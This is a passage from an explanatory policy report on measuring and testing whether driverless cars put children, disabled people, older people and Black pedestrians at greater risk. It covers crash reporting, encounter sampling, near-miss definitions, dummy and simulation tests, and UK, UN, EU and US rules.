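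The data are scarce partly because the cars have a good record. If they had pedestrian crashes as often as human drivers do, researchers would have the 140 they need within about two years. Researchers therefore need to count something other than injuries.

### Who encounters the cars, and where

All these calculations assume we know how often the cars encounter children, but the 10% figure is invented. Suppose researchers eventually have reports of 140 crashes, 25 of them involving children. Compared with other pedestrians, children's risk is about twice as high if they account for 10% of encounters, about four times as high if they account for 5%, and slightly lower if they account for 20%.

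A census doesn't show how often people in each group encounter driverless cars. Children may make up a fifth of a city's population but very few of the people on its streets at 11 p.m., when robotaxis are busy, though they may be most of the people on some blocks on a school morning. Some wheelchair users avoid streets without kerb ramps, and some older people stay at home after dark. Companies also choose where to operate, so a fleet may spend much of its time in nightlife districts and little in suburbs where families live.

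Even correct counts of encounters can mislead, because some encounters are more dangerous than others. Imagine that the cars injure one person per 10 million encounters by day and four at night, whoever the person is. The first group has 20% of its encounters at night, and the second has 50%:

first group: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 injuries per 10 million encounters

second group: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 injuries per 10 million encounters

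The second group appears to face 56% more risk, although the cars treat both groups identically. Researchers can remove this false difference by comparing the two groups once for daytime and once for nighttime.

Crash rates depend on place at least as much as on time. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A group that lives mainly in cities or districts with dangerous streets will have more crashes, whatever kind of car is involved.

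Race is the hardest case, because large differences already exist with human drivers. Matthew Raifman and Ernani Choma estimated in 2022 that Black Americans die at about 2.2 times the rate of white Americans per mile walked. This is probably partly because Black Americans are more likely to live near wide, fast roads with few safe crossings. Drivers' behaviour may contribute too. In a 2015 field experiment at a crosswalk in Portland, Oregon, Black volunteers waited about a third longer than white volunteers, and twice as many cars passed them before one yielded.

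A driverless car that yields equally to everyone could reduce the part of this difference that comes from drivers, but it could still hit Black pedestrians more often if it encounters them on more dangerous roads. Researchers can adjust for the road to learn whether the software treats people equally on the same street, or leave out the adjustment to learn whether people are equally safe, which is what matters to someone who has to cross a six-lane road to reach a bus stop. They should publish both results and compare each with results for human drivers in the same neighbourhoods.

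### A reporting scheme that could answer the question

The easiest improvement would be to add two boxes to the federal form, one for the age band of any person struck and one for a visible mobility aid. Bands such as under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 64, and 65 or over would be precise enough. Companies could answer "unknown" and correct the entry later from the police report. NHTSA expects about 2,810 initial five-day reports on automated driving systems a year. If the boxes added five minutes to each report, the total would be about 234 hours a year, or 1.2% of the time companies already spend on reporting. Companies shouldn't guess race from video, since researchers working from photographs found it hard to label skin consistently even as light or dark.

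Researchers also need to know how many encounters the cars have with each group. The cars' sensors already record these encounters, and a company could draw 10,000 at random and have trained annotators label each short clip instead of classifying every pedestrian. If 10% of the people were children and 1% used wheelchairs, the sample would estimate those shares to within about 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively. The sample would have to cover different districts and times of day, and researchers would need larger samples to study each district or time separately.

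If a company preferred to count automatically, it would have to correct for the software's mistakes. Suppose that an audit shows the software labels 5% of adults as children and 10% of children as adults, and that it classes 13.5% of all pedestrians as children. The true share is then

(13.5% − 5%) / (100% − 5% − 10%) = 10%

Without the correction, the company would overestimate children's exposure by a third and make their risk look lower than it is.

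Counting near misses would shorten the wait for enough events, but only if every company counted them the same way. Traffic researchers often measure post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. NHTSA could define a near miss as a post-encroachment time under one second with the car moving faster than 10 mph, or any case where the car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for a person. This definition might exclude the San Francisco toddler, because the car was only pulling away from a stop sign. A broader one would include her, but also many ordinary encounters in slow traffic.

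If such near misses were 100 times as common as pedestrian injury crashes, Waymo would have 140 of them in about three months. Detecting a doubled risk for a group that makes up 1% of encounters would take a little over two years.

If the car itself counts encounters and near misses, a child it never detects is left out of both counts, so the worst failures would make the record look better. Companies should therefore keep a random sample of raw recordings and analyse them later with slower, more accurate software. If the car first detected a child 30 feet away, that software can also trace her back through earlier images to find when she first came into view. Comparing the delay between those two moments across groups would help show whether the gaps found in photographs matter on the road.

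Near misses also can't show how badly people would have been hurt, which matters most for older people. Linking crash reports to hospital records would show how severe injuries were, including those that appear later. NHTSA has experience with this kind of work. For about two decades from 1992, it funded states to link police crash records with medical records. Hospital records could also supply people's race and some disabilities that no camera can detect.

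Pooling data from all operators would add events, though at first most would still come from Waymo. The pooled data should identify each operator, because a larger company's better record could otherwise obscure the fact that a smaller company's cars often endanger older people. Every operator would also have to report how many miles its cars drive.

NHTSA plans to replace the order with a permanent regulation and could include the scheme in it. Reporting age bands and mobility aids needs no new technology, so NHTSA could require that first. It could try out the near-miss definition with a few companies before making it compulsory.

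### Privacy and trade secrets

The privacy objection is partly valid. If the public data showed that a car had struck a wheelchair user in a small city in March, neighbours might know who it was. Disabled people also have reason to worry about passing cars labelling them as disabled. But NHTSA can't legally publish information that identifies someone, and it already withholds the day of each crash.

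The federal database of fatal crashes lists the age and sex of everyone killed, with the date and place. An age band given with only a month and a city reveals much less. For mobility aids, NHTSA could publish national totals and give only approved researchers access to individual cases. Hiding every small number would be a mistake, because with seven crashes that would hide all of them. For encounters, companies could report only totals and delete each sampled clip once annotators have labelled it and auditors have checked the labels.

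The case for commercial secrecy is weaker. A victim's age reveals nothing about a company's software, and Waymo already publishes its mileage and the locations of its crashes. Near-miss rates are more sensitive, because a rival could use them to learn where a system performs badly. Publishing them could also unfairly make a company look worse if its better sensors record more near misses. A common definition of a near miss and outside audits would reduce this unfairness, and delaying publication by six months would make the figures less useful to rivals.

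NHTSA could also compare the groups itself. It can demand confidential material, and in its Santa Monica inquiry it asked Waymo for all video of the 30 seconds before contact in each incident under investigation. If it also asked every operator for a random sample of encounters, it could make the comparison and publish only the results.

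## Which tests before deployment would find group-specific failures

A developer can look for differences between groups before its cars enter service, using recorded images, a test track and simulation.

### Test images labelled by group

A developer can repeat the photograph tests on its own detector, with images from its own cars. The main difficulty is finding enough children. Suppose the detector misses 24% of adults and 29% of children, and the developer wants to measure that 5-point gap to within 2 points, with 95% confidence. Adults are so numerous that the uncertainty in their miss rate hardly matters, so the number of children needed is roughly

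*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / 0.02²

where *p* is the miss rate for children. A more accurate detector needs fewer children for the same precision:

| Adults missed | Children missed | Children needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 860 |
| 10% | 15% | 1,220 |
| 24% | 29% | 1,980 |

*Bias Behind the Wheel* included 591 children, enough to establish a 20-point gap in detection between children and adults. A sample that size would measure a 5-point gap only to within about 3.7 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 1 to 9 points. Narrowing the margin to about 2 points would take 1,980 children. To find that many at the same rate, annotators would have to label about 67,000 people in 28,000 images. If two annotators each spent half a minute on every person, the work would take about 1,100 hours, a small expense for a company with thousands of cars. A separate result for night would need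 another 1,980 children photographed in the dark. Each sample must consist of different children, because 40 images of the same child add little more information than one.

A company whose cars carry lidar can avoid much of this work. Lidar measures people's height, so software could pick out everyone under about 1.4 metres for annotators to check. This would find most wheelchair users as well as children. The annotators would still need to search some images without this shortlist, because it would omit any child the lidar missed.

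Testing a detector on labeled data can reveal that it misses people in a particular group only if someone labeled that group, and it can't show whether the car would have braked anyway.

### Track tests with dummies

A track test covers the whole car, from its sensors to its brakes. The best-known come from Euro NCAP, a European body that gives new cars safety ratings. It uses an adult dummy and a child dummy about as tall as a six- or seven-year-old. A moving platform carries the dummy across the road, timed so that the car will hit it unless the car brakes. The adult dummy walks out from the near side at 5 km/h in one scenario and runs from the far side at 8 km/h in another. The child dummy emerges from behind parked cars at 5 km/h. Testers repeat the runs at increasing car speeds, up to 60 km/h.

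Euro NCAP designed these tests for automatic emergency braking in cars with human drivers, but they would also work on a driverless taxi. One weakness is that the child in the test moves at only 5 km/h (about 4.6 feet per second), less than half the speed of the running child in the earlier calculation, so a car could pass the test and still be unable to stop for a child who sprints.

The dummies' clothes can matter as much as their size. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes night tests of emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature, in three 2023 cars. Each car approached an adult dummy at 25 mph with its headlights on low beam. The table shows how much speed the cars lost on average before reaching the dummy, on a crosswalk lit to the 20 lux that the US government recommends.

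| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The strips help human drivers recognise a moving person, and road workers wear similar ones. Yet the Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a dummy wearing them, though both slowed for the same dummy in plain black. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) suggests that the software may have detected separate pieces instead of one human shape.

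The dummy wore its strips over black, but real work clothing is usually bright orange or yellow, so Kidd and Spivey left open whether road workers' own clothes would cause the same failure. A later study by the motoring organisation AAA, which used the clothing that roadside assistance workers wear, makes it more likely that they would. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the effect of this clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

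Driverless taxis may not have the same weakness. The three cars in the IIHS study relied on cameras, and two also had radar. A taxi with lidar would get strong reflections from the strips and may do much better. A developer could test this on a track in a few days.

Standard test dummies represent people on foot, and neither Euro NCAP's set nor the one SAE recommends includes a wheelchair user or someone with a white cane. Such dummies could be built. A real wheelchair would damage the test car, so the dummy would need a soft replica that reflects radar and laser light as a metal chair does. A dummy of a cane user should sweep its cane from side to side.

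Track time limits what these tests can find. Kidd and Spivey needed 167 runs to test three cars in 26 combinations of direction, lighting and clothing, with no more than three runs per combination for each car. Three runs are enough to find a failure that happens nearly every time. But a car that fails one run in ten would pass all three 73% of the time, and a tester would need about 30 runs of each combination for a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

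### Changing the person in a simulated scene

In simulation, a developer can run the same crossing twice and change only the pedestrian. The street, the light and the parked cars stay the same, so they can't create a false difference between groups.

This also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 difficult crossings, first with an adult and then with a child walking at the same speed.

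| | Car stops for the child | Car fails to stop for the child |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops for the adult** | 870 | 25 |
| **Car fails to stop for the adult** | 5 | 100 |

The car fails in 10.5% of crossings with the adult and 12.5% with the child. If these were two unrelated sets of 1,000 crossings, the 2-point gap would have a margin of error of nearly 3 points and could be due to chance. Because the scenes are the same, only the 30 crossings with different outcomes contribute to the gap, and the margin of error falls to about 1 point. The developer could then have the child run to measure how much her behaviour adds to the risk.

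A developer can also have a program search for failures. Varying ten properties of a scene, such as the person's height, clothing and walking style, with five values each, gives almost 10 million combinations. The program runs a few hundred of them, scores each by how close the car came to the person, makes small changes to the worst ones and repeats. It may find a failure after thousands of runs instead of millions. The search does not measure how often a failure would occur on the road, and it can make comparisons between groups misleading. If the program tries 50,000 scenes with wheelchair users and 5,000 with other adults, it will probably find more scenes in which the car hits wheelchair users, even if the car treats both groups equally.

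Simulators have improved quickly. In February 2026, Waymo announced one that generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have never recorded. ReactBench-AD builds on real recordings, so most of each scene is authentic. But neither provides miss rates by age or disability, and people are harder to simulate than simple objects such as traffic cones. In the X-World study, further training on simulated images alone made a detector worse at detecting real wheelchair users.

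The best way to check a simulator is to repeat some of its runs on a track. If a simulated Honda brakes for a dummy in reflective strips and the real car doesn't, the developer knows not to rely on the simulator to test the effects of clothing.

### Replaying recorded encounters before an update

A developer that has done all this must still test again when it changes the software, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed. The cheapest way to retest is to keep a library of recorded encounters, feed their sensor data to each new release, and compare its output with the previous release's.

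Developers have to compare releases separately for each group, because an overall improvement can hide a new fault. Suppose a library holds 100,000 encounters, of which 1,000 involve wheelchair users. The old release brakes too late in 100 encounters, including two with wheelchair users. The new release brakes too late in 80, but ten involve wheelchair users. The developer would see 20% fewer failures overall and might release software that fails wheelchair users five times as often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when extra training narrowed two posture gaps and widened a third.

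Checking many groups is likely to produce false alarms. If a developer compares 20 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is about 64% even when performance has not got worse for any group. The developer can check any worrying result on a second set of recordings before delaying the release.

Replay needs computer time and storage but no new driving. Its main limitation is that a recording contains only what the sensors captured from the path the car took. If the new software would have braked earlier, a simulator has to fill in the view from further back and estimate how the pedestrian would have reacted. Replay also can't test an encounter that no car has had, and a library of recordings from Phoenix may contain very few people in heavy winter coats.

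### Asking the people at risk

Developers can test for encounters that no car has recorded only if someone thinks of them. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a French transport ministry document, discusses lists of scenarios that would cover the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations. Engineers can write much of a list like this from traffic law and crash statistics, but they are unlikely to include a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet unless they have met someone who does.

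Developers could hold workshops with disabled people, crossing guards, school-bus drivers and firefighters, then test the situations they describe in simulation and on a track. A guide-dog user could explain what her dog does when a silent car stops halfway across a crosswalk. A crossing guard would know that children run back for things they have dropped.

Workshops are cheap, but they are small enough to miss rare behavior. A workshop with 20 wheelchair users has an 88% chance of including someone who does a particular unusual thing if one in ten wheelchair users does it, but only an 18% chance if one in 100 does. Participants also cannot predict quirks of the software. For example, a road worker has no reason to suspect that reflective strips might make a car less likely to stop.

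Regulators need this advice as well. In 2025 the UK government asked how it should judge the safety of self-driving vehicles, and 65 organisations replied. According to the Department for Transport, none was a disability group, although other respondents raised concerns about wheelchair users, guide dogs and people who move in unusual ways.

### What the law requires

As of late 2026, none of the main sets of rules requires a developer to report test results by age or disability before deployment.

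| Rules | Status | Most relevant provision on groups | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Act passed in 2024, safety principles still in draft | No disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users | Not required |
| United Nations | Agreed in June 2026, not yet in force | A general duty to show that the system is safe | Not required, and no numerical performance targets |
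| European Union | In force since 2022 | Cars must detect road users, including wheelchair users | Not required |
| US federal government | No approval before deployment | None specific to driverless cars | Not required |
| California | Permits required | Taxi companies must plan for disabled passengers' safety | Not required |

Britain comes closest. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft. Its sixth principle includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and its seventh includes consideration towards children, older adults and disabled people. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September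 2026 as the consultation's closing date. The full framework should be ready by late 2027, according to a minister's letter summarised in the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

The sixth principle concerns only increases in risk, so cars that made everyone safer could satisfy it while protecting wheelchair users less well than other pedestrians. Without results by group, the government would also find it hard to tell whether a company had met the principle.

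Advisers had recommended more than the draft principles include. In 2022, the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation recommended that developers examine their data and systems for unfairness to particular groups, and that regulators monitor how risk is distributed among road users as well as its overall level. The same year, the Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, recommended that developers submit an equality impact assessment with their safety case. The draft principles don't mention this assessment, but the government hasn't yet settled the details of authorisation and could ask for one there. Public support seems likely, as 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question in 2025 wanted a principle on equality and fairness.

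The United Nations rules will matter in many more countries. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of one of them, draft Regulation 185, on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must use a safety case to show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that the rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures. A regulator could therefore ask for results by group when it examines a safety case, but a company can comply without them if nobody asks. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal during the drafting to make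 the safety case address road users who can't be expected to behave predictably, such as children.

The European Union does set some performance requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a driverless car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view, but only if the pedestrian is crossing at 5 km/h or less. A running child can reach 11 km/h and many electric wheelchairs 8 to 10 km/h, so this requirement doesn't cover them at those speeds. If a pedestrian is hidden at first, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. By Waymo's rounded figures, its car in Santa Monica slowed by about 18 km/h before it hit the girl.

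Companies may use Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance for demonstrating compliance. ETSC, a European road safety organisation, complained that the draft regulation's tests focused on other vehicles and included too little on pedestrians and cyclists in cities.

The regulation also forbids cars from weighing lives by "personal characteristics" when harm is unavoidable. This rules out a car programmed to hit an old man instead of a young one, but not a car whose detector misses children more often than adults, because that car isn't choosing between people.

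The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment for cars that park themselves, comes closer to a test by body size. It requires such a car to stop for the smallest vulnerable road user it is designed to detect, but the manufacturer specifies how small that is. If the manufacturer chose a dummy the size of a seven-year-old, the basic tests would not check whether the car stops for a toddler, though the approval authority can demand additional tests.

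In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal regulation sets safety requirements specifically for automated driving systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. It also describes the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026 that would expand NHTSA's authority and aim to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Its summary of the bill does not mention results by group.

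California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to get a permit before deploying driverless cars. The company must certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. The state's taxi regulator also requires a passenger safety plan that covers disabled people, but that plan is not evidence of how the cars respond to a wheelchair user crossing the road.

### Tuning to the test, and delay

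Companies have a good argument against fixed tests, which is that engineers can tune the software to a dummy they know will wear a black shirt and cross at 5 km/h. The reflective-clothing study supports this worry. The Honda failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips, although it had earned IIHS's second-highest night rating, "advanced", in tests with a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey themselves warn that standard dummies may encourage narrow design.

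The tests should be less predictable. A tester could publish the range of heights, clothes, speeds and mobility aids, then draw a different combination for each car. If a company tuned its software to the whole range, the software would improve. Secret test images are harder to arrange, because driverless cars carry different sensors in different places and one company's recordings won't suit another's software. An independent auditor could instead choose test images from each company's own recordings and keep them out of training.

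Tests can also push companies to improve. IIHS says carmakers are working on night-time braking in response to its ratings. AASHTO Journal reports that the systems AAA tested avoided 60% of night-time collisions in 2025, up from none in 2019.

The other main objection is that more testing delays a technology that prevents injuries. Some respondents told the UK government that a stricter safety standard would slow deployment and raise costs. Opponents of a fairness principle argued that the UN rules already covered the subject, so a separate British requirement would add complexity without making anyone safer. But the UN rules let companies decide how to demonstrate safety, and a safety case that gives only an average can't show whether the cars are safe for each group.

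Delaying a new service to run these tests does some harm, but often little. Waymo estimates that its cars have had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. At that rate, a four-week delay to a service that would drive 100,000 miles a week would result in about one additional injury crash. Most of these tests don't require a delay, because a company can label images, run simulations and hold workshops while it maps a new city.

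Delaying an update usually does even less harm, since the cars keep driving with the old release. But if an update fixes a known danger, the company could install it at once, run the group comparisons immediately afterwards, and keep the cars away from the affected places until it has the results.
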